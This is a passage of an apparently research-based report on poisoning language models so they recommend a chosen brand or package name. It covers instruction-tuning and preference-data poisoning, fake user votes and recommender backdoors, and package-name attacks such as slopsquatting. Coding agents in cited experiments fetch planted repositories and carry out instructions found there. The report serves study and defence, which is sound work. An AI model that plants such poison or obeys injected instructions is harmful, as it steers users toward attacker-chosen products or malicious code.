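| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 62.8 | 82.5 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.1 | not reported | 98.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | not reported | not reported | 99.9 |

The table has no column for zero poisoned examples. McDonald's is so well known that a clean model would presumably recommend it fairly often when asked about fast food, so part of each figure may be ordinary preference. The increase from left to right is therefore better evidence of poisoning than any single number. Gibble, an invented company, avoids this problem because its rate without poisoning would be zero.

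Automation did not make the attack much more effective. Four older methods, two of which insert a conspicuous trigger into the request, reached success rates of 88.6% to 100% on the three open models with 200 examples. The agent made the examples look natural and made them easy to produce. A complete run with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes on one graphics processor.

The two OpenAI models are the closest these experiments came to testing a leading commercial system, although both are now old. Li and colleagues could not change the weights directly, so they uploaded the poisoned dataset to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a private copy of a model on a customer's data. The results therefore concern poisoning such a copy after OpenAI has finished its own training.

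### Whether larger models resist

In the largest systematic comparison, *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, each on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the models insert particular years, animals, places or personal names into poems and stories. None of these targets was a brand, but making a poem mention Guatemala for no reason is much the same attack as making it mention a restaurant.

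For 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version of the attack made the target appear in more than 70% of poems. Averaged over all models and versions, the rate was 38.8% for poems, and 22.0% and 12.3% for two kinds of story. On unrelated tasks, the target appeared in about 0.5% of answers, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average.

Model size had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the task and attack design. The partial correlation between size and attack success was 0.05, and the two largest models, both from the Qwen family, were among the easiest to poison. This result doesn't refute the trend among OPT models, since a comparison across families can hide a trend within one. But it gives no reason to expect a model with 32 billion parameters to be safe because of its size.

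The design of the poison mattered more. Mentioning the target five times in each poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the rate. Longer outputs were harder to poison. Models could also learn to insert any member of a class instead of one fixed item. Models that saw seven different years in the poisoned examples produced 39 on average, most of them not in those examples. This failed with personal names, which are more like brands. The models mostly repeated the few names they had seen, and the rate was 12.7%, compared with 50.4% for a single fixed name.

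In *PoisonForge*, targets that are common on the web tended to be easier to plant, but in the AutoPoison experiments an invented brand had the largest effect. *PoisonForge* used only one fixed word or name for each category, so the effect of a target's frequency is hard to separate from that of its type. For example, "birds" is more common than "Michael Jackson", but it is also much easier to fit into a poem. Neither study settles whether fame makes a brand easier or harder to plant.

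The tuning method made the largest difference. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues, the average rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when they updated all the weights. They think LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in a small part of the model. However, the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Chaudhari and colleagues updated all the weights in their experiments with phishing links and bs5, and their attacks still worked. Updating all the weights is evidently not a reliable protection, although it may help under some settings.

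### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Poisoning becomes harder as datasets grow if an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training data, but not if a fixed number of examples is enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

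The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo.

These were triggered attacks, and a preference for a brand may behave differently. A trigger phrase is absent from the clean data, so no clean example shows the model what else to do when it sees the phrase. The clean data for a brand preference may be full of counterexamples. If people ask for running shoes in the training set, the honest replies name other brands, and each of them pushes against the poison. Let p be the number of poisoned examples for one kind of request and c the number of clean examples of the same kind, none of which names the target. A model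 that fitted this data perfectly would name the target at the rate

> P(target | this kind of request) = p / (p + c)

With 25 poisoned examples and no clean ones for the same kind of request, the rate would be 100%. With 475 clean ones it would be 5%, and adding a million examples about chemistry would change neither figure. This is only a rough guide, because real models don't fit their data perfectly, and what they learn from one kind of request affects their responses to others. But it suggests that the poison's share of the whole dataset is the wrong quantity to watch. An attacker needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the pattern, and clean examples for the same kind of request must not outnumber them.

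The experiments fit this account but don't test it. In the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues, the added clean data consisted of harmless requests, and there were always as many harmful requests without the trigger as with it. The added data was therefore irrelevant to the planted behavior. Biased-Roots and *PoisonForge* had no clean examples of the target task in the tuning set. AutoPoison kept its total at 52,000 examples and AutoBackdoor kept its clean examples at 1,000, so the number and share of poisoned examples rose together in both. A direct test would hold the poisoned examples constant and add honest recommendations for the same kind of product.

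The pretraining experiments by Graf and colleagues come closer to this situation because they used three pairs of rival names that ordinary web text already discusses. On average across the pairs, poison making up 0.001% of the tokens shifted their smallest model's preference by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% by 9.5 points and 0.1% by 18.6 points. A hundred times as much poison therefore produced about six times the effect.

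### How far the results carry to frontier training

The evidence is strongest for companies that fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand examples from a public repository or a vendor, because the experiments on Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o closely resemble that practice. These companies also face a realistic risk of distilling a poisoned teacher model, since they may have no way to inspect its training data.

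A frontier developer's training differs from these experiments in ways that mostly make the attack harder. The tuning set is larger and more likely to contain honest examples of any common request. The developer may filter it heavily or have a trusted model rewrite the replies. The experiments also repeated each poisoned example by making several passes over small datasets, up to ten in Biased-Roots. That may matter less than it seems, because Chaudhari and colleagues found that fewer passes hardly weakened the attack. The largest model of known size in any of these experiments had 32 billion parameters.

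More important, the researchers usually measured the planted behavior right after the poisoned tuning, whereas a frontier model goes through further training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effects of their pretraining attacks survive that further training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. When they continued pretraining on clean data alone, a planted habit of switching from English to German slowly weakened. Clean instruction tuning similarly removed most of a planted preference from Graf and colleagues' larger models. But when the instruction-tuning data itself is poisoned, only preference training and reinforcement learning are left to remove the planted behavior.

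Research on unpoisoned models suggests that preference training can change which brands a model recommends. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compares the brand that models name first in a category with the brand they recommend. Models typically answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Across 102 models, the two answers differed in 26 of 42 categories. The researchers looked for the source of this difference in three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Instruction tuning mostly left the recommended brand unchanged. The recommendation changed during direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse the change.

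Preference training might therefore change an advertisement that an attacker plants during instruction tuning. None of the brand-poisoning experiments followed a planted brand through preference training, so they don't show whether it would fade. The brand might even benefit, because preference training in these open models moved recommendations away from the most obvious brand, and the brands that models recommend are mostly niche ones. The preference data contained almost no comparisons between brands, so the shift must have come from more general lessons about what makes an answer better.

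## Can ratings and user feedback plant the same preference?

A rating carries much less information than an example answer. The writer of an example chooses every word the model will imitate, while a rater only marks one of two existing answers as better. Ratings can still teach a model to favor a brand, because preference training shifts the model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one.

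### From a comparison to a change in the model

To learn from comparisons, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score r and that raters tend to prefer the answer with the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

> P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

How often raters choose A depends only on the gap between the scores. They choose A half the time when the scores are equal, 73% of the time when A's score is higher by 1, and 95% of the time when it is higher by 3.

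In the older method of preference training, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these scores and then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the model from before preference training and defines an answer's score by how much more likely the answer has become since then:

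> r(answer) = β × log( P_now(answer) / P_before(answer) )

The constant β sets how large a change in probability corresponds to a given change in score. Before training, the probabilities haven't changed, so both scores are zero and the Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer an even chance of being preferred. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, which makes the rater's recorded choice more probable under the formula. The adjustment is strongest when the rejected answer has the higher score, and it fades as the preferred answer's score moves ahead.

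Suppose a customer asks for advice on running shoes and the model produces two answers:

> A: "For a first pair, choose a cushioned shoe, such as a Norvane."
>
> B: "For a first pair, choose a cushioned shoe, such as a Brooks."

Norvane is an invented brand, and we assume its shoes are as good as those from Brooks. An answer's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The two answers differ only in the last word, so the terms for the earlier words cancel when DPO compares them. A vote for A therefore only makes "Norvane" more likely relative to "Brooks" at the point where the model names a shoe, and teaches the model nothing about cushioning or beginners.

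Equal quality also makes a small group of dishonest raters powerful. If one rater in five always picks Norvane and the others choose at random because they see no difference, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A model that fitted a share q of votes for A perfectly would change the odds of Norvane against Brooks by a factor of

> (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common setting, winning 60% of the votes would multiply the odds by about 58. A brand that was 200 times less likely than Brooks would then be about 3.5 times less likely. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, so the actual change would be smaller. But if the honest raters had a reason to prefer B and chose it 90% of the time, A would win only 28% of the comparisons, and training would make Norvane rarer.

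### Editing the preferred answer

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested content injection through preference data on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers poisoned 3% of a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,800 comparisons, or some 4,800 comparisons. In each of these, GPT-4o-mini lightly revised the preferred answer to mention a target, while the rejected answer stayed the same. For example, when a user asked how long it takes to travel from New York to California, the revised answer gave the travel time "if you're driving a Tesla". The other targets were Starbucks, Trump and immigration. The researchers also added a short stock question to the end of each poisoned request as a trigger.

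An automated reward model scored the Starbucks revisions at 60.4 on average, compared with 59.1 for the originals and 54.9 for the rejected answers, so these pairs were less evenly matched than the two shoe answers. The revisions were also about a third longer than the originals. The model trained on this data could still pick out the target from among several differences because the same name recurred in thousands of pairs.

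After DPO, the researchers compared each poisoned model with a clean counterpart on 8,552 test requests, with and without the trigger. Clean models mentioned either brand in at most about 0.1% of their answers. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, for eight of the models.

| Model | Tesla, trigger | Tesla, no trigger | Starbucks, trigger | Starbucks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
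| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8b | 5.6 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 2.8 | 94.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.1 | 8.9 | 25.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8 | 0.6 | 97.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 3.8 | 0.7 | 77.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4 | 0.3 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 66.5 | 0.2 | 54.4 | 0.1 |

The attack worked extremely well on some models and hardly at all on others. Across all 22 models, the median increase with the trigger was 4 points for Tesla and 18 for Starbucks. A small increase doesn't show that a model is robust, though. With other triggers, the increase for Tesla on Llama-3-8b went from 5.6 points to as much as 96.6.

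Without the trigger, most models behaved almost like clean ones, because the other 97% of the comparisons had neither the trigger nor the revised answers. Llama-2-13b, however, mentioned Tesla nearly as often without the trigger as with it, so it had learned something close to a general preference for the brand. Every content-injection experiment in *POISONBENCH* used a trigger, so this unintended result is the paper's best evidence about preferences that don't depend on one.

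Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase over the four targets was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the largest. In the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 at 13 billion. The attack had little effect on either Yi model. Training the larger one for up to five passes over the data instead of one still left the increase below 10 points for the two targets tested.

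Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14b, their fit was

> log(mention rate) = 153.99 × poison rate − 7.36

They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but under this formula, poisoning 0.1% of the data would multiply the mention rate by only 1.17, from 0.064% to 0.074%. Each additional percentage point would multiply it by almost five. The fit is also unreliable. At a poison rate of 3%, it predicts a mention rate of about 6.5%, a tenth of what the main experiment found, and the corresponding formula for Trump on Llama-3-8b predicts a rate above 100%. The experiments show that more poison has more effect, but they don't establish a formula for calculating a safe amount.

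Poisoned example answers were more effective than poisoned comparisons. When the researchers planted the same content during instruction tuning, the average increase for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was 86 points, compared with 4 points through preference training. For Llama-3-8b, the increase was 95 points compared with 43, and for Qwen-1.5-14b it was 97 compared with 82. Instruction tuning directly trains the model to write the target, whereas DPO trains it only to favor one answer over another, which the model can partly learn to do from other differences between the answers.

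The most susceptible model, Qwen-1.5-14b, also became less helpful on triggered requests. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to 100 such requests with the dataset's original preferred answers. It judged the clean model's answers more helpful 58% of the time, but the Starbucks-poisoned model's only 34% of the time.

### What a rater can do without editing

The attacker in *POISONBENCH* could rewrite answers, but an annotator who only compares them can favor a brand only when an answer already mentions it. In the original dataset, Tesla came up 109 times in over 320,000 answers. An annotator who voted for it every time would have influenced far fewer comparisons than the 4,800 that the researchers altered.

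Brand comparisons are just as rare in newer data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports that, among requests for recommendations in the 260,000 comparisons from Olmo 3's preference training, only three preferred answers and one rejected answer name the brand that models typically recommend. This scarcity limits a dishonest annotator, but it would help an attacker who can insert his own comparisons, because almost no honest ones would contradict them.

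In many training pipelines, a language model judges which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu 3, another open model, and DPO moved Tulu's choices 8 percentage points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. This evidence is indirect, because the test used a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data, but it suggests that a judge can pass on its brand preferences through ratings that are almost never about brands. A poisoned judge might pass on a planted preference in the same way, and searching the training data for the brand's name would then find very little.

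### Votes from an ordinary user

Many chatbots let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) note that providers periodically update their models with this feedback, citing a post from OpenAI. They studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers, all of which the model writes itself.

A user can get around this restriction by putting a false statement in the prompt and asking the model to choose at random between it and a true one. When the model repeats the false statement, the user upvotes the response. In elicitation tests, GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, so a stronger model would not necessarily refuse. The researchers ran their training experiments on Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023, and checked the results on a Qwen model of similar size. They mainly used KTO, a method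 related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs of answers.

The standard training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were the attacker's. One experiment planted an imaginary African animal called a wag. Given a choice between a false description of the animal and a correct denial that it exists, the model later chose the false description 65% of the time, up from 5%. Another experiment planted false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, and the rate of false choices rose from 34% to 81%. The model's general ability hardly changed. In the animal experiment, its scores on a short version of the MMLU benchmark stayed around 60%.

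The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its old answers about the planted facts. It repeated such a claim in 16% of its answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious. But with only 200 malicious ratings, the model wrote a planted security flaw into 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily change how often a model does something it already does than teach it something new.

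If they are right, a well-known brand would be easier to promote by voting than an invented one. The model already recommends Brooks fairly often, so a user could ask ordinary questions about shoes and upvote any answer that mentions Brooks. The invented brand, Norvane, would never appear unless the user put it in the prompt. The study planted no brands, so this is a conjecture.

DPO also produced a much smaller effect than KTO. In the DPO version of the animal experiment, the researchers report an 11% rate of false choices relative to the model before tuning, and false claims in 5% of open answers. They call this comparable to the KTO result, but the corresponding KTO rates were 51% and 65%, depending on the form of the attack. The 11% rate does support their narrower claim that the weakness is not unique to KTO.

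The researchers generated the votes with a script instead of recruiting real users, then retrained the model and asked it plain questions without the attacker's prompt. They infer that the planted behavior would reach other users because all users of the updated model share the same weights. This inference is sound, but it assumes that the provider trains on the malicious votes.

### Fake customers and marked products

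Online shops also learn from what customers click. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) studies recommenders built on a language model. These recommenders read the titles of items a user has clicked and predict which item from a list the user will want next. The paper's attack, BadRec, adds fake users to the training data. Each has a random or copied click history and then chooses an item whose title contains a trigger, such as a few odd characters.

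With 1% of the training data poisoned, the recommender LLaRA picked the marked item in 96% to 100% of tests across music, film and game datasets. A clean recommender picked it at most 7% of the time in the tests with one kind of marker. The researchers marked a randomly chosen item in each test, so the poison did not make LLaRA favor any particular product. Accuracy on unmarked lists stayed about the same or rose slightly. A single poisoned example was enough for a second recommender, TALLRec, but that was about 6% of its 16 training examples.

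BadRec's trigger is in the product's title, whereas the triggers in the chatbot experiments are in the user's request. The seller controls the title, and can promote any product by adding the trigger to it. Ning and colleagues imagine an insider who plants the trigger and sells it to retailers. An untriggered brand preference favors only one name, but it needs no change to the listing and could also affect a chatbot that answers from memory rather than from a list of products. It would also be harder to remove. Scanning titles for out-of-place text reduced BadRec's success on LLaRA to almost zero, but a brand name is not out of place in a title.

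BadRec also poisons example answers rather than ratings. Each click history serves as a request and the item chosen next serves as the correct reply, so no user compares two answers. A brand name repeated in the fake users' choices could conceivably act as the marker and give the recommender an ordinary preference for that brand, but Ning and colleagues didn't test this.

### Would a provider's safeguards stop the attack?

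Providers combine feedback from millions of people, which might dilute a few hundred malicious votes. Hillel and colleagues modeled this dilution for the financial news. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time. But the ordinary ratings came from a general dataset of conversations, and, as with example answers, unrelated clean data does little to dilute the poison.

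Honest votes on the same question should help far more. In the shoe example, if 100 dishonest votes were added to 10,000 from people with no preference, Norvane would get 50.5% of the total. By the formula above, its odds against Brooks would then rise by only 22%, compared with the 58-fold increase when one rater in five was dishonest. Combining votes therefore protects popular questions better than obscure ones, where an attacker's votes may be the only votes. None of these studies tested a planted preference against honest ratings of the same products.

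Sampling makes the attack harder. If a provider trains on a random 1% of its feedback, an attacker has to cast about 10,000 votes to get 100 of them into training. Limits on votes per account would then force the attacker to use many accounts. None of the three studies simulated this, so "200 ratings" means 200 that reach training, and the attacker could have to cast many more.

Fu and colleagues tested a filter on preference data, but only against a different attack, which swapped preferred and rejected answers to make the model worse. Training on the 10% of comparisons that scored highest for following instructions reduced the damage to Llama-3-8b's helpfulness from 48 points to 8. Part of this improvement may have come simply from discarding most of the data, and the poison with it. The filter might be less effective against brand injection, because the revised answers in that attack were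 about as good as the originals.

Hillel and colleagues did not model filtering, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. Their prompts would be fairly easy to catch, since few honest users ask a chatbot to choose at random between two sentences they supply. A vote for a well-known shoe brand after an ordinary question would look like a vote from a satisfied customer. The provider would have to examine many votes together to notice that the same accounts keep rewarding the same name.

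## Why can the choice of a package name compromise a program?

A package name matters more than a brand name because installing the package can let its author run code on the user's machine.

### From an import line to running code

When Python reaches the heading parser's first line, `from bs4 import BeautifulSoup`, it looks on the programmer's own machine for a module called `bs4`. If there is one, Python runs the module's code. If there isn't, the program stops with an error, and the programmer or coding agent normally responds with an install command:

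```
pip install beautifulsoup4
```

A Python package can have a different name from the module it contains. For example, `import cv2` needs the package opencv-python, and `import PIL` needs Pillow. Python doesn't translate one name into the other, so the programmer or the model has to know the package name or guess it. Someone who wants Beautiful Soup and guesses `pip install bs4` is requesting a different package from beautifulsoup4, but the guess is safe because Beautiful Soup's developer also registered bs4 to keep others from taking it.

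Pip, the standard installer for Python, looks up a package's name in a registry, normally PyPI, and downloads the newest version that meets the project's requirements. It then does the same for each package that the first one depends on, and for their dependencies in turn. The installer for JavaScript, npm, works in much the same way. A programmer who types one name may therefore receive a dozen packages from people he has never heard of. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) points out that one infected package in this chain can be enough to compromise a whole product.

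The package's code may run before the program does. Pip sometimes builds a package by running a script that the package's author wrote, and npm packages can include commands that run during installation unless the user has turned them off. Otherwise, the code runs when the program imports it. In either case, it normally has the user's permissions, including access to files and saved passwords.

JavaScript programmers can also use npx, which downloads and runs a package with a single command. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database tool's documentation and getting an error because the package it named did not exist. If somebody had registered that name, npx would have displayed the package's name and version and asked whether to proceed. He writes that he would have agreed, though nothing in the prompt would have shown whether the package was malware.

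Anyone with an email address can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. So a programmer who installs a package by name has to trust that the name belongs to whoever they think it does. Attackers have found several ways to exploit this trust.

### Typosquatting

A typosquatter registers a name that resembles a popular package's and waits for people to mistype the popular one. The technique is older than coding assistants; Nikolai Tschacher wrote a master's thesis about it in 2016. Spracklen and colleagues cite more than 1,200 documented attacks over six years that relied on confusing package names, not all of them typosquats. This is a count of attacks, so it doesn't show how often a misspelled name leads to an infected machine.

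Registries block some of these names. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats names as identical if they differ only in capitalization or in the use of hyphens, underscores and periods. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 nonexistent package names that several models had suggested, the team replied that 41 of them could still be registered under these rules. On npm, an organization can own a prefix, called a scope, under which outsiders can't register packages, and npm replaces malicious packages it removes with empty placeholders. Both registries have introduced two-factor authentication, which protects the accounts of existing maintainers but doesn't stop someone from registering a misleading package name with a new account.

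### Dependency confusion

Companies also write packages for internal use and keep them on private servers. Suppose a company called Acme has a package named acme-billing, version 1.4.2, and its build machine searches for packages both on Acme's server and on PyPI. One of Acme's projects asks for version 1.4 or later. An attacker who has learned the name, perhaps from a list of dependencies that Acme published by accident, uploads his own acme-billing to PyPI and numbers it 99.9. Pip doesn't give either source priority. It pools the candidates and installs

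> the highest version ≥ 1.4 from either source

which is the attacker's. If the project had required exactly version 1.4.2, the installer would have ignored version 99.9. Acme could also have let the machine search only its own server.

Alex Birsan, a security researcher, disclosed this attack in 2021 after getting his own test packages to run inside Apple, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. The companies' code spelled the package names correctly, but the installer fetched his packages instead because they had higher version numbers.

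Packages with inflated version numbers still appear. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, describes a campaign on npm with packages numbered 99.9 "to float above legitimate packages". Some stole credentials, while others contained no harmful code and looked like the work of researchers seeking bug bounties. Such researchers accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages entering OSV, a public vulnerability database, between October 2024 and January 2025, so counts of malicious packages overstate the number of criminals.

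### Package hallucination

Language models are a new source of wrong package names. A model writes a package name like any other text, one likely token after another, so it can produce a plausible name that nobody has registered. An attacker can then register a package under that name and wait for someone to install it. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

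The standard measurement of how often models name nonexistent packages is a study by Spracklen and colleagues, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They gave 16 models coding requests based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The models named packages 2.23 million times. In 440,445 cases (19.7%) the package did not exist, and these cases involved 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's three models and 21.7% for the 13 open models, so the overall figure mostly reflects the open models.

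The 19.7% is a share of the packages named, not of programs. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command. For the rest, the researchers asked the model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the original task needed. A programmer who hits an import error might well ask the same, but some of the invented names may never have appeared in the code.

An attacker benefits most from a name that the model invents repeatedly. The researchers took 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each ten times on four of the models. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Lowering the randomness of the output can't remove the problem, because for some requests the invented name is the model's most likely answer.

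Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package's name, and 48.6% were at least six edits away, so blocking misspellings of popular packages would leave most of the invented names available. Real JavaScript packages accounted for 8.7% of the names. Different models also tended to invent different names, and 81% of the names each came from only one model.

### Newer models and agents that look names up

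Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of their answers contained at least one such name. These rates are close to those of OpenAI's 2024 models, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, now does about as well as the others. The comparison across years is rough because Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages.

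All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products. Earlier versions of the paper gave the number as 127 and wrongly included 26 names from correct import lines, where the module and its package have different names. More than half of the 104 names are one edit away from the name of a real package, so the errors these models share look more like typos than the 2024 errors did.

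Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, only 25 appeared in a registry within about six months. One of the 25 has a malware record. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to reserve the names. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

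These models answered from memory. An agent that can consult a registry or search the web should make fewer mistakes, although there is little direct evidence on packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), adding retrieved information to the prompt cut the average rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of the models tested were very small.

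The closest evidence on agents concerns code repositories. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked the coding agent Cursor CLI to copy projects from GitHub by name alone, so the agent had to work out who owned each one. When the agent searched the web first, it found the right owner in 93.4% of 939 runs. When it didn't search, it named a wrong owner in 99.1% of 442 runs, because the projects were recent and it could rarely recall who owned them. Models asked without tools about projects from 2013 to 2018 were wrong only 0.9% of the time. Whether the agent searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request.

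Checking that a package exists also stops working once an attacker has registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested small open models with a checker that looked up each name on PyPI and then judged whether the package's details looked suspicious. Of its 179 flags, 90 were for names that already existed. The checker relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether there was a GitHub link, so the flagged packages were not necessarily malicious. Of those 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, the module name for Pillow. In those cases the model's code was probably correct, and the danger would have come from using the module's name to install the package.

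### Invented names in the wild

An invented name can also spread through documents that agents read. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one such name, react-codeshift, to a single change in a public repository in October 2025. The change added 47 "skill" files (written instructions for AI agents) that a language model had generated. At least two included a command to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name appears to combine two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People copied the files, and by the time Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, it was in 237 repositories.

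Eriksen published an empty package, so nobody was harmed. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners and mirrors fetch every new package. It then had between one and four downloads a day for five days. He attributes these later downloads to agents following the skill files, since downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero. This is plausible, but download counts don't show who downloaded the package, and it could have been people following the same instructions.

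Spira and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this, which they call adversarial HalluSquatting. It uses invented GitHub repository owners and invented agent skills rather than packages in a registry. They asked six models, without tools, for the command to copy ten recent and popular projects. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of responses, and in 27% the named account did not exist and anyone could have opened it. All six models made some of the same wrong guesses.

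The researchers opened one such account and placed instructions for AI agents in a repository there. They asked six coding assistants to copy the real project. In 20 trials per test, the assistants fetched the planted repository and carried out its instructions 20% to 65% of the time. In similar tests with invented skills, three general-purpose assistants did so 40% to 100% of the time, in ten trials each. In these attacks the agent reads and follows planted text, so the harm doesn't depend on a program importing anything. But like slopsquatting, the attack starts when a model guesses a name that an attacker has already claimed.

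Companies' own websites contain unclaimed names too. Some sites publish a file called llms.txt, which lists and summarizes their pages for AI systems. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes work by researchers at an Israeli startup, who scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. Of 8,265 llms.txt files, 120 (about 1.5%) pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that a plugin had produced two thirds of the 584,107 files it examined, so many site owners may never have read theirs.

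The researchers registered a handful of the names with packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, they had a response from a Fortune 500 company, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports "a few dozen more" after that. The article lists possible origins for the dead references, including renamed packages, copying errors and text that a model invented. The results therefore show that agents follow installation instructions in documentation, but don't measure hallucination.

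### What a training poison adds

The attacks differ in who makes the mistake and in how much the attacker has to know.

| Attack | Who makes the mistake | Does the name exist beforehand? | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A person who mistypes a name | No, only the name it resembles | Predict the typing error |
| Dependency confusion | Whoever set up the installer to search public sources too | Yes, on a private server | Learn the private name |
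| Package hallucination | The model | No | Predict the name the model will invent |
| Poisoned training data | The model, because of its training | Only if the attacker registers it early | Cause the model to write the name |

When a wrong name is already in public documents, as with react-codeshift, a slopsquatter can search for it. Otherwise he has to query models and hope that they keep producing the names he finds. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) distinguishes this general kind of hallucination from a targeted kind, in which the model writes a name that the attacker chose. The paper induces the targeted kind with malicious skill files, but poisoned training examples can also induce it.

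The difference in frequency can be very large. The number of installations an attacker can expect is

> installs = requests × P(name | request) × P(install | name)

In Churilov's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 named nonexistent packages 1,098 times in response to 39,969 prompts, using 605 different names. On average, each invented name appeared in about 0.0045% of responses, or 45 times per million requests. A poison that made the model write one chosen name in 1% of responses would make that name appear 10,000 times per million. The poisoned models in the "bs5" experiment wrote the planted name far more often than that. The average for invented names understates what a slopsquatter can achieve, because it covers many topics and a name may come up nearly every time on one of them. But slopsquatters can only use names the model already invents, and few people may ask about the topics where those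 names appear.

A slopsquatter may also be unable to register a name because the registry prohibits it, it falls within an organization's scope, or someone else has already claimed it. An attacker who poisons the data can choose an available name and register it before the model's release. Programs that import the package would then work, and a check that it exists would succeed. The attacker can also choose which kind of request triggers the recommendation, such as a request for code that handles payments, to reach the machines he wants to target.

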